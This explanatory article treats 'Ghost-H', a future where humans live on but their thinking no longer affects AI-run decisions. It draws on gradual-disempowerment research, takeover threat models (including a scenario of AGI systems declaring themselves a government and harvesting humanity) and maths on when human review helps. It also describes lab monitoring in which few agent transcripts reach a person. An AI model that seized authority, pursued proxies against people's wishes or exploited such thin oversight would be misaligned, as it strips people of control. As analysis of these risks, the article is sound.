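# Ghost-H: humans who stay alive but contribute no thinking in a world run by AI

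## What is the Ghost-H scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Ghost-H is a possible future in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, while artificial intelligence (AI) does all the thinking that affects what happens. People still hold opinions, argue and sign documents, but their thinking has no effect on what their society learns or decides. The term is rare and has no established literature. Most of the relevant debate uses other terms, such as gradual disempowerment and human obsolescence.

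In a hypothetical Ghost-H town, the residents eat well, live long and keep busy. Each autumn an AI system forecasts the town's revenue, weighs a new bus route against repairs to the school roof, and sends the council a budget with an explanation. The councillors read the explanation, find it sensible and click "approve". At the clinic another system reads the scans and picks the treatment, and a doctor countersigns. Teachers deliver a curriculum that AI wrote. The university publishes research that AI proposed, carried out and checked, but the listed authors are professors who have read only the abstracts. Elections still take place on schedule, and residents are free to object.

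If all these people had clicked without reading, the budget, the diagnoses, the lessons and the papers would have come out the same. Ghost-H is the scenario in which humans' cognitive contribution, the difference their thinking makes to a result compared with what AI would have produced alone, has fallen to nothing. The council's approval has become nominal oversight, which the rules require but which changes no outcome.

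Ghost-H covers residents whether or not they have become worse at thinking. Epistemic agency is the capacity to form, test and revise beliefs by one's own effort, and to answer for them. A councillor could keep that capacity in full and study the town's accounts every evening for pleasure, but still have no effect on the budget. Her grandchildren might never acquire the capacity. "Epistemic disempowerment" is the general term for losing either the capacity or its effect on what a society believes and does.

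### How it differs from other AI futures

In most well-known stories of AI catastrophe, people die. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes one in which two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any intellectual task a human can) declare themselves a government. A minority of humans side with them and win a global war against the rest. The systems then build a fleet of robots and an economy that does not need people. The few survivors do not notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters. Finally, the systems harvest the living world, including humans, for building material and fuel. Ghost-H stops short of that last step, but the survivors in the story already live in something close to Ghost-H before it happens. A humanity without influence could therefore be either an alternative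 to extinction or a stage on the way to it.

Ghost-H does not require a war or a coup either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot among AI systems, as institutions replace people one task at a time wherever AI is more competitive. The town could have reached its condition this way, without anyone being able to say when it happened.

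Ghost-H is different from mass unemployment. The doctor, the teachers and the professors in the town all have jobs. KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, says that unemployment is about whether people still have positions, whereas the prior question is whether they take part in running their civilisation by exercising judgement. A population with no paid work would not be in Ghost-H if it spent its free time deliberating, voting and steering the machines that feed it.

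People in the Ghost-H scenario are still conscious, and they feel pleasure, boredom and grief like anyone else. This distinguishes it from a scenario discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a civilisation keeps growing while it optimises human consciousness away. He called this a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Ghost-H is closer to "normative extinction", which Salon (2023) explains as a future in which humanity has successors but they lack some capacity that one considers very important. The people in Ghost-H, however, need not be successors. They may be the same humans, or their ordinary descendants, and all that is missing may be the connection between their thinking and the world.

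### Earlier versions of the idea

Writers worried about this long before computers existed. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), almost nobody can live on the Earth's surface any more. Each person lives alone in a small, windowless room, and a global Machine meets every need of body and spirit. Most people welcome this because they distrust first-hand experience. They have forgotten that humans built the Machine, and they put its needs above their own. They call the few doubters "unmechanical" and threaten them with "Homelessness".

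These people do not regard themselves as idle. The woman, Vashti, listens to lectures on the music of remote periods and moves in a circle that longs for new ideas. UnHerd, a British magazine, highlights the detail that comes closest to Ghost-H, which is that her contemporaries consider ideas from direct observation nearly worthless and put most trust in "tenth-hand" ones that have passed through a long chain of historians. They are busy with ideas, but their thinking affects nothing. Forster's ending is less useful as a guide, because the Machine breaks down and the people who depend on it die. The story can therefore be read as a warning about fragile infrastructure, whereas Ghost-H concerns the more awkward case in which the Machine keeps working.

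The German philosopher Günther Anders named the wider theme in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("the obsolescence of man"), whose first volume appeared in 1956. He described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with the well-made things they have produced. On this view, humans can become outdated relative to their own products while still alive and healthy.

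Within AI safety, the usual starting point is *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought failure would probably not match the familiar picture of a malicious system that surprises its makers and seizes a decisive advantage. In one part of his two-part story, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society better and better at getting whatever it can measure, and the result is a slow-rolling catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which raises three objections to this story but claims that none is decisive, explains the mechanism clearly. Easily measured goals are always easier to pursue than vague ones, but the gap is much wider for machine-learning models than for people and human institutions. As AI grows more powerful, it therefore pushes the measurable goals well past the point where they still track what anyone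 wants. A town's satisfaction scores might rise every year while the things they were meant to measure get worse.

Readers disagreed about how that story ends, which matters for whether Ghost-H could last. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews took Christiano's whimper to mean "human irrelevance" without extinction. Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, objected that such wording misleads people into imagining a future without robot armies. He argued that AI systems with bad goals would eventually control military force and dispossess humanity. Christiano accepted this for the other half of his story, in which systems that seek influence come to dominate, but partly disagreed about the whimper. He expected developers to succeed at the obvious task of building machines that do not kill people, so videos of the world would "still look fine" after things had gone wrong. Seeing the problem would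 require engaging with facts too complicated for humans to follow. But he conceded that this period might be short, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later.

Shulman went further and called the intermediate states unstable. If people have fairly well-behaved AI, he argued, they will use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo existing manipulation. But if they have lost the power to undo it, they will lose nearly all control of the future. The only mixed outcome he could imagine was one where some states were under their AI systems and others were under humans who had kept command of theirs. By his argument, the town will soon either recover or get much worse. Neither man had data on this, and both were reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

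Shulman's dilemma may fit Christiano's scenario better than it fits Ghost-H, because Christiano said in the same discussion that he was describing what happens if people fail at "intent alignment", which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. The town's systems may not have this fault. They may have no goals of their own and produce budgets that the residents would be glad to have if they understood them. In that case the residents have little to undo and face no hostile power ready to destroy them. Elsewhere Christiano has tied the condition less closely to bad goals. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely risk scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

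*Gradual Disempowerment* turned this line of thought into a general argument about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues consider people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They look at the economy, culture and the state, and distinguish two degrees of loss. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Under relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy through capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income, but the share of national income that goes to human labour tends toward zero and people play a shrinking part in economic decisions. Strong growth figures hide the shift. In the extreme case, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no human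 can understand, for goals that don't matter to any human.

The comfortable form of Ghost-H resembles relative disempowerment, but it is defined by whether humans contribute any thinking, not by the resources and influence that Kulveit and colleagues consider. A shareholder who owns half the town's data centres and follows her AI adviser on every vote has plenty of resources but contributes no judgement. Kulveit and colleagues are also more pessimistic, and think that a permanent, global loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction, since human flourishing takes up a good deal of the world's resources.

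The idea has since spread under various names. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) is mostly about superintelligence but places the real risk in "our progressive surrender of critical thinking". *The Human After the Reboot* describes "epistemic bootstrapping", the habit of thinking only after the machine has.

### KunYuan's "subjecthood death"

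The closest match to Ghost-H is a 2026 essay by KunYuan on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss risks to humanity's survival, among other topics. KunYuan presents it as a position piece, separate from an academic paper on the same subject. KunYuan runs TRANTOR LABS, a company of just over a dozen people that first made AI companion products and now works on designing AGI. KunYuan wrote the essay in Chinese, translated and refined it into English with substantial help from AI systems, and takes responsibility for its claims. The essay relies mainly on conceptual argument and invented scenes, so it is more useful for seeing how one might state the worry than for judging whether the worry is justified.

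KunYuan begins by asking what people want to protect when they talk of protecting humanity. They may mean the biological population, its preferences, its rights, its institutions or its future potential, and they switch between these meanings without noticing. KunYuan answers that the living human species is always what is at risk, but that the species can suffer a fatal harm other than death. It can lose the conditions for "subjecthood", which includes judging, taking responsibility, checking beliefs against reality, creating meaning and shaping the future.

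The essay gives this loss a name in each of three "layers" of language:

- **The theoretical layer.** "AI-mediated hollowing of human subjecthood" names the process. AI defines the problem, screens the evidence, ranks the options and supplies the reasons before a person begins to judge, and the person keeps a formal place in the workflow.
- **The end-state layer.** "Subjecthood death" names where the process leads: the species lives, production and institutions carry on, and humanity has ceased to be "the subject of its own future".
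- **The research layer.** "Risk to the realization of subjecthood at the level of civilizational conditions" names the category that KunYuan wants scholars to examine. The claim behind this cumbersome phrase is that people learn and exercise judgement through schools, courts, laboratories and governments, so that damage to human participation there is more than a private misfortune.

KunYuan thinks each name serves a purpose. Without the theoretical term, the problem breaks up into separate anxieties about school, work and politics. The end-state term conveys how serious the problem is, and the research term is meant to stop people from dismissing it as rhetoric.

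Some of the hollowing is visible, as when AI takes over roles and pushes people out of them. KunYuan is more concerned about people who stay in their roles. In one of the essay's scenes, AI matches precedents, ranks statutes and drafts an opinion for a judge, who revises the wording and issues it. The court's records show a human judge at work, but the judge may have no way of seeing which precedents the system passed over or which readings of the law it left out of the draft. The town council is in the same position with its budget.

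KunYuan does not claim that subjecthood death has already occurred, and sets four thresholds that the loss must pass before it counts as a threat to humanity's existence. It must affect basic capacities such as judgement and responsibility, not only particular jobs or skills. It must spread across education, science, law, government and other key systems, so that none of them can correct the rest. It must be hard to reverse, and it must weaken the next generation's abilities as a whole. Irreversibility matters most. Adults who come to rely on AI can retrain, in KunYuan's view, because they remember what independent judgement was like. A generation that never acquired it would have nothing to compare itself with, and could hardly teach its own children what it had missed.

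The essay also lists findings that would count against its diagnosis. KunYuan says the diagnosis must be narrowed or abandoned if people recover real participation after AI has entered their institutions, or if children who grow up with AI turn out to frame problems and test evidence as well as their parents did. KunYuan refuses to accept three other observations as counterevidence: that humans still make the decisions, that AI's recommendations are usually correct, and that people can switch it off at any time. One would expect all three in a hollowed-out society, just as a patient with a disease that numbs pain will report feeling fine. The logic is sound, but it means that ordinary signs of a healthy society can no longer reassure anyone, so the theory depends on somebody being able to measure human judgement directly.

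Subjecthood is also a broader idea than Ghost-H requires. The town's residents might find a great deal of meaning in friendship, worship or gardening, and might take full responsibility for how they treat one another. KunYuan would presumably count some of that as subjecthood preserved. The town would still be a Ghost-H world, because the test concerns what gets known and decided.

### Where it falls among existential catastrophes

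An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Philosophers included the second part to cover disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks sorted them into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity can never develop into something greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation emerges but realises only a narrow range of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

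The town could belong to more than one of these classes, depending on what the AI does with the rest of the world. If AI maintains everything as it is and nothing further ever happens, the outcome looks like a crunch. If an AI civilisation advances rapidly while human concerns disappear from it, the outcome is better described as a whimper, the class that Kulveit and colleagues identify as a precursor to their own argument. They quote Bostrom's description of a future in which evolutionary development erodes "our potential or even our core values", and his remark that early choices may determine whether humanity takes that path, however long the decline takes.

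Toby Ord, another philosopher, used a simpler scheme in *The Precipice* (2020). He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and listed three forms of it, namely extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Ghost-H could count as the third if it were permanent. Ord also classified dystopias by who wants them and allowed that nearly everybody might want one, so the town could still be a dystopia even if its residents were content. Kulveit and colleagues, who cite Ord, take a similar view of relative disempowerment. Even if quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to ends it chose, which they regard as an enormous loss of potential. The classifications do not resolve whether people who live well have lost that much, because that is a dispute about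 values.

Disempowerment has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats "permanent human disempowerment" as a separate endpoint from extinction and collapse, one that could happen even while people survive and prosper materially. The paper divides the route there into three steps: people transfer consequential authority to AI, they lose meaningful agency, and they lose any realistic means of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence, and handing over decisions establishes only the first. Suppose a town council can still stop using its AI budgeting system, find an accountant who understands the books, and run the town for a year on that accountant's advice. It has delegated a great deal, perhaps foolishly, but it has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The situation would be different if there were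 no such accountant and nobody left in the town could train one.

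## What would count as people contributing no real thinking?

An accountant who understands the town's books has epistemic agency, at least in that field. It is less clear whether a councillor who reads the AI's explanation before approving the budget has it. Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to do to be an epistemic agent, and some doubt that anybody is one.

### What philosophers mean by epistemic agency

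In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) defines epistemic agency as the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. In *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, Gunn and Lynch (2021) define it more broadly, as the capacity to take responsibility for one's own knowledge-related states of mind and for what one adds to the information others use. A man who checks a rumour and stops believing it is taking responsibility for his own beliefs. If he also posts a correction, he is taking responsibility for what he adds to the information others use.

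In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) apply the outward part to machines, leaving open whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They count a system as an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and can shape what others come to know. By that standard, a Ghost-H world would have many epistemic agents, but few of the important ones would be human.

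The sceptics doubt that believing is something people do. Nobody can decide to believe that it is raining in the way they can decide to open an umbrella, and people don't experience themselves as choosing their beliefs. A belief seems to be a state, like being tall, rather than an action. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, describes this as the dominant view and argues against it. People criticise one another for bad beliefs all the time, and those they criticise usually defend the belief instead of protesting that they had no choice. Simion infers that people are responsible for their beliefs, and therefore that believing is an exercise of agency. Being a state doesn't rule this out, since sitting in a chair is also a state but, unlike height, is up to the person.

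Her inference works only if responsibility requires agency. *Epistemic responsibility without epistemic agency* denies this, arguing that people can be answerable to the norms of belief without being agents in the ordinary sense. The dispute remains open, but it has limited bearing on Ghost-H, where the activities that would stop making a difference are judging, reasoning and inquiring. Simion also points out that these involve agency as much as any ordinary action does.

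A second disagreement is about how demanding the standard should be. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, distinguishes two levels of knowledge. A woman can have "animal" knowledge of who directed a film without remembering where she learned it or how good the source was, and people rely on this kind of knowledge for most of daily life. "Reflective" knowledge also requires her to have a sound view of how likely she is to be right. At this level, she decides whether to affirm, deny or suspend judgement partly by assessing her own competence. Sosa divides that competence into her skill, the shape she is in (awake, sober, alert) and her situation (such as whether there is enough light to see by).

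Simion requires much less than Sosa. On her account, people exercise epistemic agency whenever they do something that epistemic norms govern and nothing obstructs their capacity to respond to evidence, even if they respond poorly. A liar exercises his epistemic agency badly, but a suspect who confesses falsely after prolonged psychological torture does not exercise hers at all, because the torture has blocked her capacity. An official who signs a report without reading it has made no reflective judgement by Sosa's standard, but Simion would say that she has exercised her agency poorly and that people may blame her for it. If her employer had locked the report away, Simion would say that her capacity was intact but obstructed.

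Coeckelbergh is mainly interested in milder obstruction. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. He then adds AI to her surroundings. A propagandist may use it to target her, or her social media feed may leave out people who would disagree with her. AI may also keep showing her correlations between skin colour and success, so that she looks at statistics instead of asking about causes. Claire can still change her mind, but that takes more work than keeping the belief. Coeckelbergh calls his position "medium voluntarist", meaning that what people believe depends partly on their will and partly on their surroundings. He also suspects that power divides people into epistemic agents, who shape their own beliefs and those of others, and "epistemic patients", who mostly receive them.

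Elgin's *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) treats people as agents rather than onlookers, who exercise much of their agency together. According to a summary by New Books Network, she argues that individuals both rely on and add to shared resources, such as a community's standards for correcting mistakes, so independence and dependence strengthen each other. In Ghost-H, people would keep using shared knowledge but add nothing that affected it.

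These accounts set different conditions because agency has several components. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven, including having goals, making decisions, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. They argue that an agent has a profile across all seven instead of a position on one scale. "No real thinking" also needs to be assessed across several components.

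### Competence, contribution and authority

"Contributing no real thinking" can mean that people no longer reason well (competence), that their reasoning no longer improves the result (contribution), or that the result no longer depends on what they decide (authority). Each meaning needs its own test. This division is only an aid to this discussion, and none of the philosophers above proposes it.

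**Competence** is the ability to reason well about the matter in hand. Sosa divides it into skill, shape (the person's current condition) and situation, so a person can lack competence without having lost any skill. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may be exhausted, or her screen may show her only a score. Simion makes the same point with a piano virtuoso under water, who still has the capacity to play but temporarily lacks the ability. Whether relying on AI weakens the skill itself is a question for experiments.

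**Contribution**, the difference that people's thinking makes, becomes a subtraction if V stands for the quality of the result:

contribution = V(human and AI) − V(AI alone)

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and its AI, working alone, would decide 930 of them correctly. An officer reviews the AI's recommendations and overturns 40, correcting 25 mistakes and reversing 15 decisions that were right. The bank ends up with 940 correct decisions, so her contribution is 10. If she had corrected 10 mistakes and reversed 30 right decisions, the total would have been 910 and her contribution would have been −20.

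Her contribution can also fall while her competence stays the same. If the next version of the AI gets 995 applications right, even a perfect officer can add only five correct decisions. Her contribution is also hard to measure in practice, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and somebody has to decide whether "correct" means profitable, fair or a mixture of the two.

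People have **authority** if the result depends on what they decide. The officer has it if the bank refuses a loan when she says no. People can have authority without contributing anything in the formula's sense. If the officer had corrected 20 mistakes and made 20 new ones, the quality of the bank's decisions would not have changed, but 40 applicants would have received a different answer because of her.

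*Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) suggests measuring how closely people and AI are coupled by how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would detect people who always follow the AI, but it would not show whether divergent conclusions were any good, since an official who decided each case by coin toss would also diverge often.

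Competence, authority and contribution don't always go together, even in ordinary people. An amateur mathematician spends his evenings proving theorems that AI proved long ago. His proofs are sound and he may be very gifted, but mathematics would be the same without him and nobody's decision depends on his work. A monarch with complete authority and little competence overrules her AI advisers and moves the capital to a flood plain, so her contribution is negative. A competent engineer with no authority notices a crack in a dam that the monitoring system has missed, but nobody reads his report.

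The engineer's contribution depends on what V(human and AI) means in the formula. He has a lot to contribute if it means the quality that he and the system would reach if somebody used his reasoning, but he contributes nothing if it means the quality they actually reach. Ghost-H concerns what people actually contribute, so a world full of ignored experts would qualify.

### The tests applied to a loan officer

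A bank officer's job might be to approve or reject an AI system's recommendations. Her job title and the bank's records could look the same in each of the following cases.

| What the officer does | Competence | Actual contribution | Authority | Ghost-H, if everyone were in her position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects more mistakes than she makes, and the bank follows her decisions | Yes | Positive | Yes | No |
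| Overrules the AI on bad hunches, and the bank follows her decisions | No | Negative | Yes | No |
| Finds real mistakes, but the bank follows the AI anyway | Yes | None | No | Yes |
| Could judge a loan, but approves everything unread | Yes | None | Yes, but unused | Yes |
| Could not judge a loan, and approves everything | No | None | Yes, but unused | Yes |

A society that kept overruling excellent AI advice for silly reasons would be poorer and perhaps in danger, but its decisions would still depend on human thinking. The officers in the last three rows change nothing, because they either have no authority or never use it to depart from the AI's recommendations.

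A harder case is an officer who reads every file closely and agrees with the AI every time for a year. She contributes nothing by that year's figures. Then a faulty update makes the system reject everyone from one district, and she notices and stops it. Her reading had value all along because she could have caught such a fault earlier in the year too. V therefore has to cover situations that might arise as well as those that did. Competence matters most here, because an unused power to refuse has value only if its holder would recognise a good reason to use it. An officer who would have missed the fault provides no such protection, however carefully she reads.

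One such officer, or even a bank full of them, would not amount to Ghost-H, because other people's thinking could still affect who gets a loan. The bank's directors may have argued for weeks about how much risk to accept, legislators may have forbidden lenders to use certain data, and the applicant may have thought hard about whether to open a bakery. In a Ghost-H world, the directors, the legislators and the applicant would all be like the officer, accepting what an AI system had already worked out.

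A workable test is whether the important results would be much the same if people had not thought about them. A test that required human thinking to have no effect at all could never be met, because somebody will always overrule something.

### Haven't people always relied on others' knowledge?

Most people who take an antibiotic could not show that it works. They trust a doctor, who trusts published trials, whose authors trusted a laboratory. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this trust is not irrational. In a passage quoted in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, he wrote that if he tried to work everything out for himself, his beliefs would be "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". Someone who already depends on strangers for nearly everything she knows might reasonably ask what she loses by depending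 on machines for some of it.

Hardwig's argument rules out describing Ghost-H as a loss of self-sufficiency, because if competence required self-sufficiency, nobody would ever have been competent. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* accepts that a thinker who relied on nobody would lead a defective intellectual life, but denies that autonomy ever meant such independence. The argument also applies to individuals. If an AI system is as reliable as the doctor, and the patient has equally good grounds for trusting it, her belief in the antibiotic is no less reasonable than when she relied on the doctor.

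Ghost-H would still change the position of people as a whole. The patient relies on the doctor, but she may be the electrician who wired his surgery. Each of them is a layperson about most things and contributes something in a few. In Ghost-H everyone is a layperson about everything that matters, and the chain of trust no longer leads to a person who worked the answer out. Sosa thinks blind trust is appropriate in everyday life, but not in a courtroom, a legislature or a laboratory, where somebody has to weigh the reasons. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI could make human review of other AI systems' work obsolete, which would extend the patient's kind of trust to settings where Sosa thinks it is inappropriate.

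A defender of Hardwig could answer that AI might do the weighing too, and do it better. If so, people would have a reason to defer, but that would not show that they were still contributing. A population could be in Ghost-H because it reasonably trusted AI on every question.

### Could the person using AI still be the one thinking?

The other objection challenges the line between the human and the machine. If a woman needs paper to multiply two long numbers, we still say that she did the multiplication, not the paper. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that things outside the skull can form part of a person's mind, and in 2025 Clark considered what this means for generative AI. If they are right, the loan officer and her AI system may together make up one thinker, and that thinker is still her. In that case, asking what she contributes apart from the AI would be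 a mistake, because it would leave out part of her own mind.

Gutoreva and colleagues go further and propose treating AI as part of the self. They observe that people have always used outside aids to remember, calculate and coordinate, and that these aids usually reorganised mental work rather than causing it to decline. This is a good reason to count aided thinking as thinking. An architect who can no longer draw by hand, but who directs her software through fifty versions of a building and rejects forty-nine for good reasons, is contributing a great deal of thought.

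The formula works for the architect because it compares the architect using the software with the software alone, so it doesn't depend on where her mind ends. The test is whether the result changes when the person is removed and everything else stays in place. Without the woman doing the multiplication, the sheet of paper stays blank, and without the architect, the software may produce a worse building. But the bank would lend to exactly the same people without the officer who approves every recommendation. One may still say that an extended mind made those loans, but its human part contributed nothing to the decisions.

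Gutoreva and colleagues want people and AI systems to constrain each other, with people setting goals and making value judgements while AI handles large-scale pattern recognition and inference. They do not count every pairing as a success, and they warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over the authority to judge without reflecting on it. They note that generative AI differs from earlier aids because it weighs evidence and recommends actions itself. An officer who approves everything has surrendered in this sense, whether or not the software counts as part of her.

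Removing the person is a less decisive test when the system has learned from her. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss "digital twins", continuously updated models of individual people. Suppose the bank builds one from ten years of a good officer's decisions, and it now decides as she would. When she retires, nothing changes, so her present contribution is zero by the formula. Yet her thinking still seems to affect who gets a loan. The extended-mind view describes this better than the formula does, at least for a while. As new kinds of business apply for loans, the system will adapt until it decides on grounds she never considered.

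## When does human judgement stop improving on what AI produces?

The loan officer's reviews may start to make the bank's decisions worse long before she retires, even if she is as good at the job as ever. When that happens depends on three rates: the share e of cases the AI gets wrong, the share c of those errors she corrects, and the share f of the AI's right answers she overturns.

### The condition for useful review

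Without a reviewer, the error rate is e. With one, it is e·(1 − c), the errors she misses, plus f·(1 − e), the right answers she spoils. Her review therefore lowers the error rate only if

c·e > f·(1 − e)

The left side is the share of all cases that she repairs, and the right side is the share that she spoils. If quality means the share of right answers, her contribution is the left side minus the right. It is positive only if she repairs more than half of the results that she changes for better or worse.

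Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 scans and gets 5% of them wrong, and a radiologist catches 60% of its errors. She corrects 300 of the 500 wrong readings, but she does net harm if she also overturns more than 300 of the 9,500 correct ones, or about 3.2%. If a better system gets only 1% wrong and she still catches 60% of its errors, she corrects 60 readings and does net harm if she overturns more than 60 of the 9,900 correct ones, or about 0.6%.

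| AI's error rate (e) | Right answers for every error | Break-even f if the reviewer catches 60% of errors | Break-even f if she catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 scans, and a radiologist corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct readings. If the system errs 5% of the time, she corrects 300 errors and introduces 190, which cuts the total from 500 to 390. If the hospital then buys a system that errs 1% of the time, she corrects 60 and introduces 198, which raises the total from 100 to 238. The hospital may never notice, because its total has still fallen from 390 to 238 since the purchase. Only someone who compared her results with the AI's own would find that she had more than doubled the number of errors. Even that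 comparison is difficult, because the error rates involved are so low. With the new system, she would break even if she wrongly overturned about 0.6% of correct readings. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 correct readings would find about six that she had overturned, and chance alone could easily make it four or eight.

In practice c and f would change as the AI improved. A better system probably loses its obvious errors first, so the reviewer faces subtler ones and c falls. She may also learn to trust the system and overrule it less, which lowers f. If she stops overruling it, both rates are zero and she does neither harm nor good. A conscientious radiologist who studied her own record might conclude that she should approve everything, so nominal oversight need not come from laziness.

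The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI's errors are missed tumours and overturning a correct reading leads only to a second scan, the hospital might count each missed tumour as ten times worse. With the 1% system, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors could then overturn about 6% of correct readings before she did more harm than good. This is a reason to keep her for longer, unless the hospital can get the same benefit by having the AI flag more doubtful scans.

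A radiologist can be much worse than the AI at reading scans and still help if she has information it lacks. Suppose 20 of the AI's 100 errors come from gaps in the records. For example, the AI might mistake an unrecorded old injury for disease, but the patient mentions the injury to the radiologist in the corridor. If she overrules the AI in those 20 cases and no others, c is 20%, f is zero, and the errors fall from 100 to 80. If she instead replaced every reading with her own, the hospital's error rate would equal hers.

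But she has to recognise when she knows something useful, and a hunch can feel like knowledge. If she thinks she has a useful fact in 60 cases and is right in only 20, she corrects 20 bad readings but spoils 40 good ones.

### Chess and early studies of human-AI teams

Chess players have already been through this change. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. For some years, people with computers could beat computers alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited how well the amateurs worked with their machines. Chess programs still had weaknesses, and a person who knew those weaknesses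 could tell when to distrust a move.

Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that someone who overrules one is far more likely to spoil a good move than to repair a bad one. The AI's error rate fell until hardly anybody's f was low enough. But chess leaves people unusually little to add, because the rules fix the goal and both players see the whole board. A doctor or a councillor might have a different aim from the AI's, or know something the AI doesn't.

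*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 studies of human-AI teams in other tasks, with more than 300 measured effects. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The gap was modest but probably real, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This is a strict comparison, because a team that beats the human alone still falls short if the AI alone would have done better.

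How the results divided is more informative than the average. Where people were better than the AI, the combination improved on people alone, but where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. This is expected from the condition for useful review, since the stronger the system, the fewer errors a reviewer has to fix and the more right answers she can spoil. If the pattern held, adding people to a task would start to make the results worse once AI overtook people at it.

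But Vaccaro and colleagues found wide variation between studies, and the AI in those experiments was far weaker than the systems of 2026. Their results are now mainly of historical interest and can't show how well a doctor, forecaster or lawyer would do with a current system that answers her questions and argues back.

### How much of AI research do people still do?

More recent evidence comes from AI developers, who have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced an index for this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out what to do about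 it, tests a solution and puts it into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

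Most of the checking at Anthropic is automatic too. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an online monitor examined their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system looks at activity afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that a person sees roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this process. However good the reviewers' judgement is, they can't correct errors that the filters never pass on. The researchers who direct the agents also see what they produce, so the reviewers aren't the only human check.

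That month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a similar account, *Research acceleration* (2026). It claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities, choose which findings deserve more work, and have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These figures also come from the company itself, which calls its measurements preliminary and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

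OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens (word fragments) its agents produce. This is weaker evidence of human control than it may seem, because an agent could influence many plans while writing very little about them. A decision to drop a project, for example, takes only a few words to write but may matter more than 10,000 lines of code.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Expertise still seems to have been valuable, even though experts did less of the work by hand.

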